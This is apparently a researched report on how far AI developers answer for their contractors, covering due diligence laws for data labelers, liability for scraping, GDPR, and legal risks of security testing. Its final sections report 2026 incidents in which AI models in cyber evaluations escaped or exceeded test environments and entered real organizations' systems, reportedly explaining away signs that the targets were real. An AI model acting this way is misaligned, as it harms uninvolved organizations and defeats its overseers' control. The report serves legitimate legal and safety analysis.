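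Governments that adhere to the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies must set up a contact point for complaints. In April 2020 the global union federation UNI complained to France's, the Point de contact national français, about Teleperformance, a Paris-based outsourcing company that runs call centers, moderates content and labels data. The contact point concluded in July 2021 that the company's handling of the pandemic broadly met the OECD's expectations, but advised it to strengthen its due diligence and its dealings with workers' representatives. The contact point made six recommendations and followed up on them. Campaigners want laws because the contact point could not fine the company or award anyone compensation.

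### Taking reasonable steps or guaranteeing the result

Due diligence is what lawyers call a duty of conduct, a duty to take reasonable steps. They call a duty to bring about a particular outcome a duty of result.

Suppose a contractor employs 100 labelers at $2 an hour but does not pay them for the eight hours a week they spend waiting for tasks. After 50 weeks it owes them $80,000, and then it goes bankrupt. The developer had paid the contractor enough to cover the waiting time, checked the payroll and sent an auditor to talk to the workers, but one of the contractor's managers had forged the records and told the workers what to say. The developer has done what a duty of conduct requires, so it would owe the workers nothing under that duty. A duty of result, such as California's wage guarantee for garment workers, would make it liable for the $80,000 however careful it had been.

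If the developer had never asked about waiting time, it would have broken a duty of conduct too, but the workers still might not get their money. A regulator could fine the developer, but the fine would normally go to the state. To win compensation, the workers would need a law that let them sue over the missing checks, and proof that proper checks would have got them paid.

For unpaid wages, a duty of result seems better, because the debt is easy to calculate and a large developer can afford it. But nobody can guarantee that a person who reviews violent videos will stay healthy, so a due diligence duty to take precautions makes more sense there. A due diligence duty can also cover treatment that local law allows, such as pay that is above the minimum wage but too low to live on, which a guarantee of unpaid wages would not address.

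### The EU directive after the 2026 amendments

The EU adopted its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive in 2024 and cut it back before any company had to comply. EAPIL's *EU Adopts Directive Amending the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* (2026) reports that the Council of the EU approved the main changes on February 24, 2026. Many summaries still give the old figures, but the consolidated text of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) contains the current rules.

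| | Original text (2024) | Amended text (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million in worldwide turnover | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover |
| Non-EU companies covered | More than €450 million in EU turnover | More than €1.5 billion in EU turnover |
| Maximum fine | At least 5% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover |
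| EU-wide rule on civil liability | Yes | Deleted |
| Last resort against a supplier | End the relationship | Suspend the relationship |
| Routine review of the checks | Every year | Every five years |
| Application | In stages from July 2027 | From July 26, 2029 |

A company must meet the thresholds for two years in a row, and a parent company can meet them through its group as a whole. Member states have until July 26, 2028 to pass the necessary national laws. For financial years starting in 2030 or later, covered companies must also publish an annual statement about their checks, unless EU accounting law already requires them to report on sustainability.

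The directive covers a company's direct suppliers, and their suppliers in turn, if their work relates to the company's goods or services. Such work includes the "development of the product or the service," which seems to describe labeling data for a chatbot. Google's duty could therefore extend past GlobalLogic to the staffing agencies that supply some of its raters.

But Google would not have to examine every agency. A company begins with a broad survey, using only reasonably available information, and then looks closely at where harm is likely to be most common and most severe. It may ask a business partner with fewer than 5,000 employees for information only if it cannot reasonably get it another way. The limits on information requests are meant to spare small suppliers from too many questionnaires.

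These limits would not excuse a developer from examining work with violent content in Nairobi, since lawsuits and press reports about it are easy to find. They may matter more for ordinary labeling. A company like Amazon, which also buys electronics and runs warehouses, may decide that miners and warehouse workers face worse dangers than people who rate chatbot answers. The directive lets companies deal with the most severe and likely harms first, and a regulator cannot penalize a company merely because it has not yet dealt with a less significant harm.

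When a company finds a problem, the directive may require it to change its purchasing practices. This partly addresses the complaint that developers set the price and deadline and then blame the contractor. The company should also ask the contractor to promise to follow the company's code of conduct, and must check whether it does. If a small contractor could not survive the cost of complying, the company may have to help pay.

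Suspending the contractor is a last resort. The client must first consider whether suspension would do clearly more harm than the original problem, as it might if a thousand people lost their jobs. If it goes ahead, it must give reasonable notice and try to soften the effects. These rules apply when a client suspends a contractor over abuses, so they would not stop a client from leaving for commercial reasons, as Meta may have done when it ended its contract with Sama.

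A worker or trade union can complain directly to the company, which must act if the complaint is well-founded. But the workers in the example above could still go unpaid, because a company has to provide a remedy only if it caused the harm, alone or jointly with someone else. If the contractor alone stole the $80,000, the developer may pay the workers voluntarily, but the directive doesn't require it to. If the price the developer paid the contractor left no money for waiting time, the workers could argue that the two companies caused the underpayment together.

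### What remains of civil liability

The original directive would have required every member state to let injured people sue a company that intentionally or negligently failed to prevent or stop harm. Even that rule excluded harm that only a business partner caused, so it would not have helped workers whose employer alone had stolen their wages. The 2026 amendments deleted the rule and left each country to decide whether a company that breaks its due diligence duty is liable to the people it harms.

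If national law does make a company liable, the claimant still has a right to full compensation and at least five years to sue, and a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence. Access to that evidence could help data workers, who often cannot show who set their quotas because the companies hold the records. If a company and a contractor cause harm together, each is liable for all of it.

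The amendments also removed a provision that would have helped unions and campaign groups sue on workers' behalf, and another that would have applied the liability rule even when foreign law governed the claim. European courts usually apply the law of the place where an injury happened. If a Kenyan labeler sued a developer in Paris, the court might therefore apply Kenyan law instead of a French rule on liability.

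This leaves fines as the main threat. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum would be €3 billion, which is a strong incentive if regulators are willing to impose it. Actual fines could be much lower, because regulators must consider how severe the harm was and what the company did to put it right.

### France and the notice to Teleperformance

France has had a due diligence law since 2017. It applies to companies based in France with at least 5,000 employees there, or 10,000 worldwide, counting their subsidiaries. They must publish a "vigilance plan" that maps risks and explains how they will assess suppliers, prevent serious harm, receive warnings and monitor the results. The plan must cover the company's subsidiaries, as well as suppliers and subcontractors with which it has an established relationship.

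A union, campaign group or other party with a legitimate interest can send the company a formal notice. If the company does not comply within three months, they can ask a court to order it to. People who were harmed can claim compensation, but they must prove that a proper plan would have prevented the harm. The law has no fines for a bad plan because France's Constitutional Council struck them out before it took effect.

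On September 9, 2026, the French postal and telecommunications workers' union CGT-FAPT, Kenya's Data Labelers Association and The Oversight Lab sent such a notice to Teleperformance over its data labelers and moderators. CGT-FAPT's *Mise en demeure de Teleperformance sur le devoir de vigilance* (2026) calls the notice the first in Europe against the parent of a major company in the AI supply chain. The Oversight Lab is chaired by Mercy Mutemi, the lawyer in the cases against Meta.

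The notice draws on interviews with current and former Teleperformance workers in Nairobi who moderated posts for a social media platform. They described sleeplessness, depression and addiction, and said the company's counseling was inadequate. Some said that they had joined protests over working conditions after a colleague, Ladi Anzaki Olubunmi, died in 2025, and that the company then did not renew their contracts.

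Many of the workers came from other African countries. Mutemi told Radio France Internationale that she had emails showing that Teleperformance told immigration officials its recruits were coming for training, not work. She said the workers were afraid to complain because they lacked proper papers. Teleperformance did not reply to the broadcaster. No court has tested these claims, and the accounts differ on at least one point. Anthony Kimani of the Data Labelers Association said the workers had no psychological support, while the union said in its statement that they had too little.

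The organizations want Teleperformance to identify the particular risks of data work, reduce exposure to violent material, pay decent wages and provide independent counseling that continues after a contract ends. They also want it to press its clients, including AI companies, not to make demands that damage workers' health. The organizations can go to court in Paris after the three months end, around December 9, 2026.

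The workers' best argument may be that Teleperformance's plan is too general. The company's *Universal Registration Document 2022* (2023) describes a map of human rights risks that relied partly on country scores from the website Our World in Data. A country score doesn't distinguish a Kenyan who books hotel rooms from one who watches footage of killings. The map also considered risks inherent in the company's business, and the notice concerns the plan for 2026, so the old document alone doesn't prove the workers' argument. But the organizations say the new plan has a similar weakness.

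If they go to court and win, the most likely result is a better plan. In 2023 a Paris court ordered the French postal company La Poste to map its risks more precisely and use that map to decide how it checks subcontractors. An appeal court upheld the decision in 2025. The first court declined to tell La Poste which measures to adopt. A similar order would make Teleperformance take psychological injury more seriously in its planning, but would not compensate anyone in Nairobi.

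Pressure on Teleperformance has produced some results before. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France* (2019) records an earlier notice in which UNI and the French group Sherpa complained that the company had published no plan in 2018 and only two pages in 2019. In December 2022 Teleperformance signed a global agreement with UNI on labor rights, which included binding commitments on content moderation, according to UNI Global Union's *UNI’s statement on Teleperformance continuing full-service content moderation* (2023). The notice may have encouraged the agreement, but it came more than three years earlier, and investors had also reacted badly to press reports about the company's working conditions. The agreement has since expired, and the New York City Comptroller's *Letter to Teleperformance from Financial Officers* says the two sides have not agreed on its renewal, largely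 because they disagree about whether it covers American staff.

The 2026 notice is against a contractor's parent company, not an AI developer. The French law is well suited to this case because Teleperformance's Kenyan business is a subsidiary. The law does not cover the platform whose posts the workers reviewed unless that platform also has a large enough French company behind it. The law may also cover fewer companies once France aligns it with the EU directive, though Teleperformance would be large enough either way.

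### Germany's weakened act

Germany's supply chain act took effect in 2023 and now covers companies with at least 1,000 employees in Germany. They must analyze risks at their direct suppliers every year, but need to examine suppliers further down only when they have solid indications of a violation. A rater employed by the main contractor's staffing agency would therefore get less protection than one employed by the contractor itself. Fines can reach €8 million, or 2 percent of average worldwide turnover for the largest companies. The act does not create a new right to sue for damages.

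Enforcement of Germany's Supply Chain Due Diligence Act (LkSG) has weakened. Taylor Wessing's *The Supply Chain Due Diligence Act (LkSG) is undergoing radical change* (2026) explains that in September 2025 the economics ministry told BAFA, the agency that enforces the act, to pursue only "serious" violations. In November BAFA switched off the online form for companies' annual reports. A government bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetzes*, would abolish the reports, though companies would still have to keep records of their checks. Campaigners were still lobbying against the bill on June 29, 2026, according to an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Keine Abschwächung des Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetzes (LkSG)* (2026).

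Workers abroad can complain to BAFA, but no complaint from data workers or content moderators is well known, perhaps partly because they do not know which companies to complain about. BAFA's *Submit a Complaint* calls for a full account of the violation from someone directly affected. Yet companies need not reveal their suppliers, and BAFA does not publish a list of the companies the act covers, as members of the Bundestag pointed out in questions to the government. Norway's law at least gives anyone the right to ask a company about its checks.

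### Which AI companies are large enough?

Google's parent, Alphabet, easily meets the EU directive's threshold, which for a foreign company is more than €1.5 billion in EU turnover. In 2024 Alphabet had about $102 billion in revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and less than 2 percent of that would have to come from the EU. The French law does not cover Alphabet, which has its headquarters in California. A German subsidiary with 1,000 employees would have to check its own suppliers under the German act, but those might not include a labeling contractor hired by the head office.

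Whether the directive covers a laboratory that mainly builds AI models depends on where the laboratory is based. A laboratory based outside the EU is covered once its EU revenue passes €1.5 billion, regardless of how many people it employs. An American laboratory that earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU would cross that threshold once its worldwide revenue passed €7.5 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic are probably large enough, though neither publishes its EU turnover. European companies must also have enough employees, so the French laboratory Mistral, which had only a few hundred in 2025, would need many more before the directive covered it, even if its revenue passed €1.5 billion.

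Most labeling companies are too small to meet the threshold. Google's reported payments to Scale were about a fifth of Scale's income, which implies a total of about $750 million a year. Scale would have fallen short even if all of that had come from the EU. Sama is unlikely to come anywhere near the threshold. Teleperformance is an exception. It had a turnover of around €10 billion in 2024, and it had 440,000 staff in 88 countries by 2023, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Class action suit launched over Teleperformance working conditions* (2023).

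Even if Scale is too small to be covered by the directive, its workers have some protection when its clients are covered, because those clients would have to consider what happens at Scale. The directive would not protect people who work for a small contractor with only small clients. If a start-up ordered data from a platform in Venezuela, neither would have a duty under the directive.

### Laws built for factories

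GIZ's *Fragmented Responsibility* (2026) argues that due diligence laws fit data work badly even when companies are large enough to be covered. GIZ is the German government's development agency, and the Aapti Institute, an Indian research group, wrote the study. The researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed 38 experts, and held three online discussions, one each for Africa, Southeast Asia and South Asia.

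The study's main argument is that these laws are designed for factories. An inspector can visit a clothing factory, count the fire exits and trace a shirt back to it. But a labeler may work at home, and the evidence of underpayment is in task logs, pay rates and records of rejected work, which the laws do not specifically require companies to disclose. Work also passes through several companies in different countries, while each law depends on national authorities. Many workers are self-employed, and the study says existing laws do not address them.

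The point about evidence is convincing. An inspector visiting Sama's office might learn whether there was a counselor, but not how long an Outlier worker had waited for tasks, which Scale's software could probably show easily. A due diligence law could work better for data work than for clothing if it required companies to check the digital records, because the software logs the work as people do it. The EU directive does not prevent a regulator from expecting such checks, and the European Commission still has to write its guidelines.

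The laws give self-employed workers some protection. The EU directive's list of protected rights includes "an adequate living income for self-employed workers," so a developer could not disregard Outlier's workers just because they have no employment contract. To enforce that right, however, someone would have to decide what an adequate income is for a person in Cairo who does 12 hours of tasks a week for several platforms.

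The study also found that people at the regional discussions, including labor organizers and local policymakers, often knew little about the European laws. Better drafting would not solve this problem, because workers cannot use a complaints procedure they have never heard of.

This evidence has limits. The 24 of the 38 experts who agreed to be named are mostly academics, campaigners and worker representatives. None is listed as working for an AI developer or a large labeling company, so the study provides little evidence about what checks companies already make or what those checks cost. The researchers give good reasons to expect the European laws to work badly, but they did not examine how the laws have affected workers in poorer countries. Some details are out of date or wrong, including the thresholds for the EU directive and the description of Kenya's outsourcing bill as a law that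 shields companies like Meta.

### Cost and box-ticking

Businesses object that due diligence is expensive and achieves little. iwd's *Vereinfachtes Lieferkettengesetz geht in die richtige Richtung* (2025), from the employer-backed German Economic Institute, warns that even the weakened EU directive could make European companies less competitive and lead them to import less from developing countries. A Bavarian business association's lobbying entry, *Abschaffung des Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichten-Änderungsgesetz* (2026), calls on Germany to abolish or at least suspend its supply chain act.

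The European Commission accepts that companies will have to pay for the checks and for any improvements that follow. For data work, the checks should be affordable. A carmaker may have thousands of suppliers, but Silva could find only 18 data contractors for Amazon. If it cost $100,000 a year to check each one properly, Amazon would spend $1.8 million a year. Amazon may have more contractors than Silva found, and subcontractors would add to the bill, but the expense would still be small for a company of its size.

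The improvements could cost much more. If 10,000 people each wait eight hours a week without pay, paying them $2 an hour for that time would cost $8 million over 50 weeks. But the workers should arguably have been paid this money already, so the cost is a weak reason not to look for the problem.

Contractors have a better complaint, because a labeling company that serves three developers may have to answer three sets of questions about the same office. A small company might lose contracts because it cannot afford the staff to answer them. To limit this burden, the EU directive restricts information requests and lets companies share the results of independent checks. It also requires the client to pay for such checks when the supplier is small.

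The criticism about box-ticking is harder to dismiss, because some supporters of due diligence laws have found evidence of it themselves. *Zwei Jahre Lieferkettengesetz*, a study by the German Protestant aid organization Brot für die Welt, looked at complaints under the German act. In the great majority of cases, as far as the complainants could tell, the company's risk analysis and response were superficial and unlikely to end the abuse. An AI developer could easily comply in the same superficial way by sending its contractors a questionnaire, collecting signed codes of conduct and publishing a confident report. Inspections may not solve this, since contractors can prepare for them.

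Businesses conclude from such failures that the laws should be repealed, while Brot für die Welt wants BAFA to check whether companies' complaint procedures work. Brot für die Welt's position is more persuasive if the laws have helped anyone, and there is some evidence that they have. Germanwatch and Misereor's *Wie wirkt das Lieferkettengesetz?* (2026) collects cases in which the German act helped people, including transport workers and people seeking fair wages and protection from toxic pesticides. Both organizations campaign for the act and chose the examples, so the cases show that it can work but don't show that it usually does.

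The best-known transport case is from 2023, when truck drivers for a Polish haulage group went on strike over unpaid wages at Gräfenhausen, a highway rest stop near Frankfurt. BAFA looked into German companies whose goods the group had carried, and the drivers eventually got their money. Some of them had also gone on hunger strike, which drew a lot of publicity, so the outcome cannot be credited to the act alone. The drivers also had an advantage over most data workers, because truckers carry freight papers that name the customer. A person who ranks chatbot answers on Outlier may not know whose chatbot it is.

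## Scraping and red-teaming, where outsiders are harmed

A novelist whose book a scraping firm has copied may know even less than an Outlier worker about which developer commissioned the copying. Outsiders like the novelist have no contract with either company and no employment law to protect them. One of the main reasons California's courts give for not letting a contractor's employees sue the client is that workers' compensation insurance covers them, but it doesn't cover outsiders. The case for holding developers liable should therefore be stronger for outsiders than for workers, and in some areas of law it is.

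Copyright law, the rules against bypassing a website's defenses, and data protection law each treat a scraping firm's customer differently. Harm from red-teaming falls mostly under tort law.

### When a supplier copies without permission

Suppose a developer pays a scraping firm for news articles. The firm copies them without permission and sends them to the developer, which copies them again onto its own servers and trains a model on them. In the United States, the developer is directly liable for its own copies unless it has a defense such as fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Getting the articles from a contractor is not a defense, and neither is believing they were licensed. The publishers need a rule that makes the developer liable for someone else's infringement only if they sue it over the scraping firm's copies.

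In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal judge held that training a model on books was fair use but that downloading pirated books to keep in a permanent library was not. Anthropic, which had downloaded the books itself, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. If a contractor had downloaded them, and Anthropic had kept copies only while it trained on them, the authors might have had to show that Anthropic was liable for the contractor's downloads.

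Vicarious liability in copyright law does not depend on anything like employment. The claimant must prove that the defendant had the right and ability to supervise the copying and a direct financial interest in it, but need not prove that the defendant knew about it. In *Shapiro, Bernstein v. H.L. Green* (1963), an independent company ran the record departments in a chain of stores and sold bootleg records there. The court held the chain liable because it could supervise the company's staff and took 10 or 12 percent of the record sales.

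A developer that approves each website and can order the firm to drop one has some ability to supervise, much more than a developer that asks for 10 million articles and receives a file. Whether the developer has a direct financial interest in the infringement is open to argument. A federal appeals court reversed a finding of vicarious liability against the internet provider Cox in a case brought by Sony and other music companies, according to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. The court reasoned that Cox's customers paid the same fee whether or not they pirated music. A developer could similarly argue that it profits from having the articles, not from the firm's failure to license them. But if licensed articles would have cost $5 million and the firm charged $500,000, the developer has probably saved most of the difference because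 of the infringement.

The other route is contributory liability, for helping or encouraging someone else to infringe. The US Supreme Court narrowed it on March 25, 2026, in the same dispute. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Significantly Narrows Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* (2026) explains that the music companies blamed Cox for failing to police customers who illegally downloaded copyrighted works. A jury had awarded them $1 billion. The Supreme Court held that a service provider is liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this intent by showing that the provider encouraged the infringement or "sold a service tailored to infringement" (opinion quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*).

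Cox had done neither, so knowing about the piracy and continuing to provide internet access did not make it liable, as Patently-O's *Knowledge Isn’t Enough* (2026) explains. Justice Thomas wrote for seven justices. Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed that Cox should win, but Sotomayor argued for keeping other forms of secondary liability, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

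The decision helps a developer that suspects its supplier of infringement but has not asked it to infringe. A publisher's argument that the developer contributed by knowingly paying for the infringement is much weaker after *Cox*. But *Cox* does not protect a developer that gives the supplier the address of a pirate library and orders its contents, because that developer has encouraged the infringement.

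Many orders will fall between these two. A publisher could point out that Cox did not care what its customers downloaded, whereas a developer that commissions a dataset wants the copying to happen. The developer could reply that it wanted only lawful copies and believed that fair use covered them. No appeals court has yet decided how *Cox* applies to a company that buys scraped data.

A developer still has a reason not to ignore what it learns. If it knowingly makes its own infringing copies, a court can award up to $150,000 per work rather than the usual maximum of $30,000.

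### Getting round a website's defenses

A scraping firm that gets past a technical barrier may also violate Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. A court can award $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. In a 2025 ruling in a case against OpenAI, a New York federal judge held that robots.txt, a file site owners use to ask scraping software to stay away, does not control access in the sense the law requires.

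In October 2025 Reddit sued three scraping firms, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy, along with the AI search company Perplexity. Reddit alleges that the scraping firms got past Google's defenses and copied Reddit posts from its search results, and that Perplexity bought data from at least one of them. Reddit created a test post that only Google's search engine could find, and says Perplexity's product reproduced the contents within hours. Perplexity has said it summarizes and cites Reddit discussions and does not train models on them.

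Masnick, in *serpapi*, a collection of posts on the news site Techdirt, objects that Reddit's users own the copyright in their posts and that SerpApi scraped Google, not Reddit. Google also sued SerpApi, in California. A judge dismissed that case because Google had not plausibly alleged that its defenses against scraping operated with the copyright owners' authority, according to Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now*. Google may refile the claim.

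A New York judge let most of Reddit's case continue on July 31, 2026, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*, although the same objection seems to threaten it. *Reddit contro Perplexity AI, la causa sullo scraping dei contenuti prosegue* (Cammarota, 2026) reports that the judge dismissed two secondary claims. Reddit has since faced antitrust counterclaims over its $60 million deal to give Google access to its posts, according to *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal* (Rijo, 2026). By mid-November the latest development was a dispute over Perplexity's choice of lawyers. No court has decided whether any of the defendants broke the law.

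Perplexity is the important defendant for AI developers because it was the customer. Section 1201 applies to whoever circumvents the barrier, which most directly means the scraping firms. But SerpApi sells search results on demand. If a customer's request causes SerpApi's software to get past Google's defenses a moment later, the customer is closer to the act than a developer that buys a finished dataset. MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (2026) confirms that Perplexity remains in the case. That does not mean Reddit is likely to win against it, since a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the claimant's facts are true.

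Reddit's separate case against Anthropic shows how a developer can benefit from hiring someone else to scrape. Reddit accuses Anthropic of sending its own bots, and Judge Trina Thompson found Anthropic bound by Reddit's user agreement, citing an alleged 100,000 visits. The judge also refused to keep Reddit's five claims in federal court (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*). A developer that buys the same posts from a contractor has not visited Reddit itself, so it has not obviously agreed to Reddit's terms.

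Reddit would then have to argue that the contractor acted as the developer's agent, or that the developer knowingly persuaded the contractor to break the agreement. Either is harder to prove than that the developer's own software visited the site. Holding only the contractor responsible would therefore reward a developer for outsourcing something it could not lawfully do itself.

In Europe, a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models closes part of this gap. The developers that signed it in 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised not to bypass technical barriers when they scrape the web or have someone scrape it on their behalf. That promise more clearly covers a firm hired to scrape for a developer than one that sells a dataset it has already compiled.

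### Who answers for personal data

Scraped pages often contain names, faces and opinions, so the GDPR may apply too. The GDPR divides responsibility between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which uses the data on the controller's behalf. Each company's role depends on what it does, even if the contract labels it differently.

The leading case on a client's responsibility is C-683/21, decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2023) describes how Lithuania's public health center chose a company in March 2020 to build a Covid app. The center's staff helped decide which questions the app would ask. The app collected names, addresses, identity numbers and locations from 3,802 people. The center never signed a contract, paid for the app or approved its release, and it handled none of the data. Lithuania's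 data protection authority nevertheless fined the center €12,000 and the company €3,000.

The center and the company each argued that the other was the only controller. The Court of Justice held that a client can be a controller if it influenced the purposes and means of the processing for its own ends, even if it did not process the data itself. The center could avoid responsibility for the public release only if it had expressly objected beforehand. Two organizations can also be joint controllers without a formal agreement, though they need not be equally responsible. The Court left the remaining facts for the Lithuanian court to settle.

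The Court also ruled that an authority can fine a controller for what its processor does. There are three exceptions:

- The processor used the data for its own purposes.
- It processed the data in a way that was incompatible with the arrangements the controller had set.
- It acted in such a way that nobody could reasonably think the controller had consented.

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls this one of the most interesting points of the decision. In *When EU Data Protection Meets AI Tools*, Guild (2024) treats the case as the Court's first ruling on responsibility for personal data that AI tools use, although the judgment never mentions AI.

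Suppose a developer orders a million photographs of people in French cities, sorted by age, and a contractor takes them from social media without a lawful basis. The developer has decided what the photographs are for and much of what the contractor must collect, so a regulator could fine the developer even if the developer had not yet opened the files. If the contractor also sold the photographs to an advertising company, the contractor alone would be responsible for that sale. If the developer had asked for public profiles only and the contractor broke into private ones, the developer could argue that the contractor had acted outside their arrangement.

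This is close to a non-delegable duty, because the developer remains responsible for the work it hands over. The main difference is that a regulator must show that the controller acted intentionally or negligently before fining it. The regulator need not show that the controller's managers knew about the violation, and the controller cannot defend itself by saying it did not realize its conduct was illegal. A careful developer whose contractor deceived it would still have a good defense.

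People who want compensation are in a better position than the regulator. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, a controller involved in unlawful processing must compensate the people harmed unless it proves that it was "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage. If several companies are responsible, each is liable for the full amount, and one that pays it can recover a share from the others. Someone whose photograph ended up in the dataset could therefore sue the developer in France, leaving the developer to seek a share from a contractor abroad.

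A developer that buys a ready-made dataset did not decide how the seller collected it, so the seller is normally the controller for the collection. The developer still becomes a controller when it starts using the data for its own purposes. The Dutch data protection authority took this approach in 2024. It fined Clearview AI, an American company that had scraped billions of photographs of faces, €30.5 million and warned that Dutch organizations using its service could be fined too.

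The GDPR gives developers a stronger reason to speak up than *Cox* does. A developer that knows about a supplier's infringement and says nothing is not liable under *Cox* for that reason alone, but the GDPR ruling in C-683/21 means it may be liable for saying nothing if it helped plan the processing. The maximum fine for breaking the GDPR's basic principles is €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

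### The legal risks for outside testers

A developer can give a tester permission to attack the developer's own model, which protects the tester from a claim by the developer, but it cannot consent on behalf of anyone else. If a test extends to another company's computers, the tester has entered them without that company's consent, whatever the tester's contract with the developer allows.

A tester whose model attacks a real system has not necessarily committed a crime. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorization, and it lets some victims with losses of at least $5,000 sue them. Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires the person to know that the access is unauthorized. A tester who honestly believes the model is attacking a simulation probably lacks that intent or knowledge, but one who sees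 that the target is real and lets the test continue has a much weaker defense. A victim could also sue for negligence, which does not require intent.

Other tests can be illegal even when they are run entirely within the developer's system. If a tester checks whether a model will produce images of child abuse and it does, the tester may have created illegal images. In November 2025 the British government proposed a law to let authorized testers make such checks.

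Independent researchers have no contract to protect them. Many developers' terms of service forbid people to probe a model's safeguards, so a researcher may lose access or be sued for doing the same work as a paid contractor. In 2024 a group of researchers asked developers to promise not to punish good-faith testing. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the federal hacking law, but this policy does not stop a private company from suing.

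### Contractors' part in the 2026 incidents

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had reached other organizations' computers during security tests. A contractor was involved in some of these incidents, but not in the best-known one.

On July 21 OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI called the test an "internal evaluation" and did not name any contractor as having run it. The models got out through an unknown flaw in software supplied by another company, which did not run the test. Outside firms later helped investigate.

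Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 of the company's own test runs, which found three incidents in which Claude models entered real organizations' systems. The tests involved an environment from Irregular, a security company that several developers hire. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they had access because of what Anthropic calls a "misunderstanding" between the two companies. According to Anthropic, neither company knew the connection was open until the review. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, and it reports that the same partner built all four tests.

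On August 4, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had entered a real website during a test by Irregular. It reported separately that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had found models from OpenAI and another developer going beyond the limits of the institute's tests. Meta also confirmed an incident involving Irregular, according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026).

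| Developer | Who built or ran the test | How the models reached the internet |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face incident) | OpenAI | They broke out of a closed environment |
| Anthropic (four incidents) | Irregular built the tests | The connection was open by mistake |
| OpenAI (separate incident) | Irregular | The connection was open by mistake |
| Meta | Irregular | The connection was open by mistake |
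| OpenAI and Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute | The institute gave them access on purpose |

Irregular's account broadly agrees with its customers'. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the company accepts that internet access was "unintentionally made available" and blames "human oversight" for a fictional target whose name matched a real website. It plans to document the setup of each test more clearly with its customers. But The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that the company did not give the total number of incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that the account contained "a lot of marketing spin."

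### Who should pay for a test that goes wrong?

Suppose a model gets into a small company's database during one of these tests, and the company spends $200,000 on repairs. If only the contractor were liable for such harm, the company would have to sue Irregular. It would have a reasonable case, because a firm that sells isolated tests should check that they are isolated. But the company would first have to find out that Irregular existed. Anthropic reported that the two victims it had been able to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

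The developer's own conduct also matters. Anthropic acknowledged that both companies could have checked the connections before the tests, watched the logs during them and reviewed the results more thoroughly. Anthropic's instructions did not tell the models which systems were off limits. It had also left off the safeguards it uses in its public products, which it says would have blocked the attacks. It had good reason to omit them because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do, but their absence made the isolation more important. A court could find that Anthropic kept control over part of the work and exercised that control carelessly. Anthropic said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone," though this is a promise about future work and not an admission of liability.

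Anthropic's later investigation strengthens the case that the contractor, Irregular, should not be held solely responsible. Irregular was responsible for an open connection that the models used, but it did not train them. Anthropic had first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning the models' tendency to act as their developer intends. After more analysis, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. It still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

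Irregular, the contractor, said it usually has about 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, which can involve thousands of simulations. The developers that hired it also contributed to the danger if they insisted on this timetable and knew that it left no time for safety checks. Irregular did not say who set the deadlines, and it did not blame the deadlines for the mistake.

A due diligence duty would have required a developer to look into Irregular's safety checks before the tests. Anthropic has now set requirements for outside partners to meet before they run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. However, the EU's due diligence directive is about human rights and the environment, so it might cover people whose private data leaked but would do little for a company that had to repair a server.

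So far the lawsuits have been against developers. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI faced a suit over its agents' attacks and that Anthropic considered liability for autonomous AI an open legal question. In November four advocacy groups asked a California court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents starting with the escape from OpenAI's own test environment, and does not name Irregular as a defendant. No court has tested these allegations. noyb, by contrast, complained only about the contractor.

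### Is the testing inherently dangerous?

If a court treated the test as inherently dangerous work, one of the American exceptions to the independent-contractor rule, the small company could hold the developer liable by proving that Irregular was careless, without proving that the developer was too.

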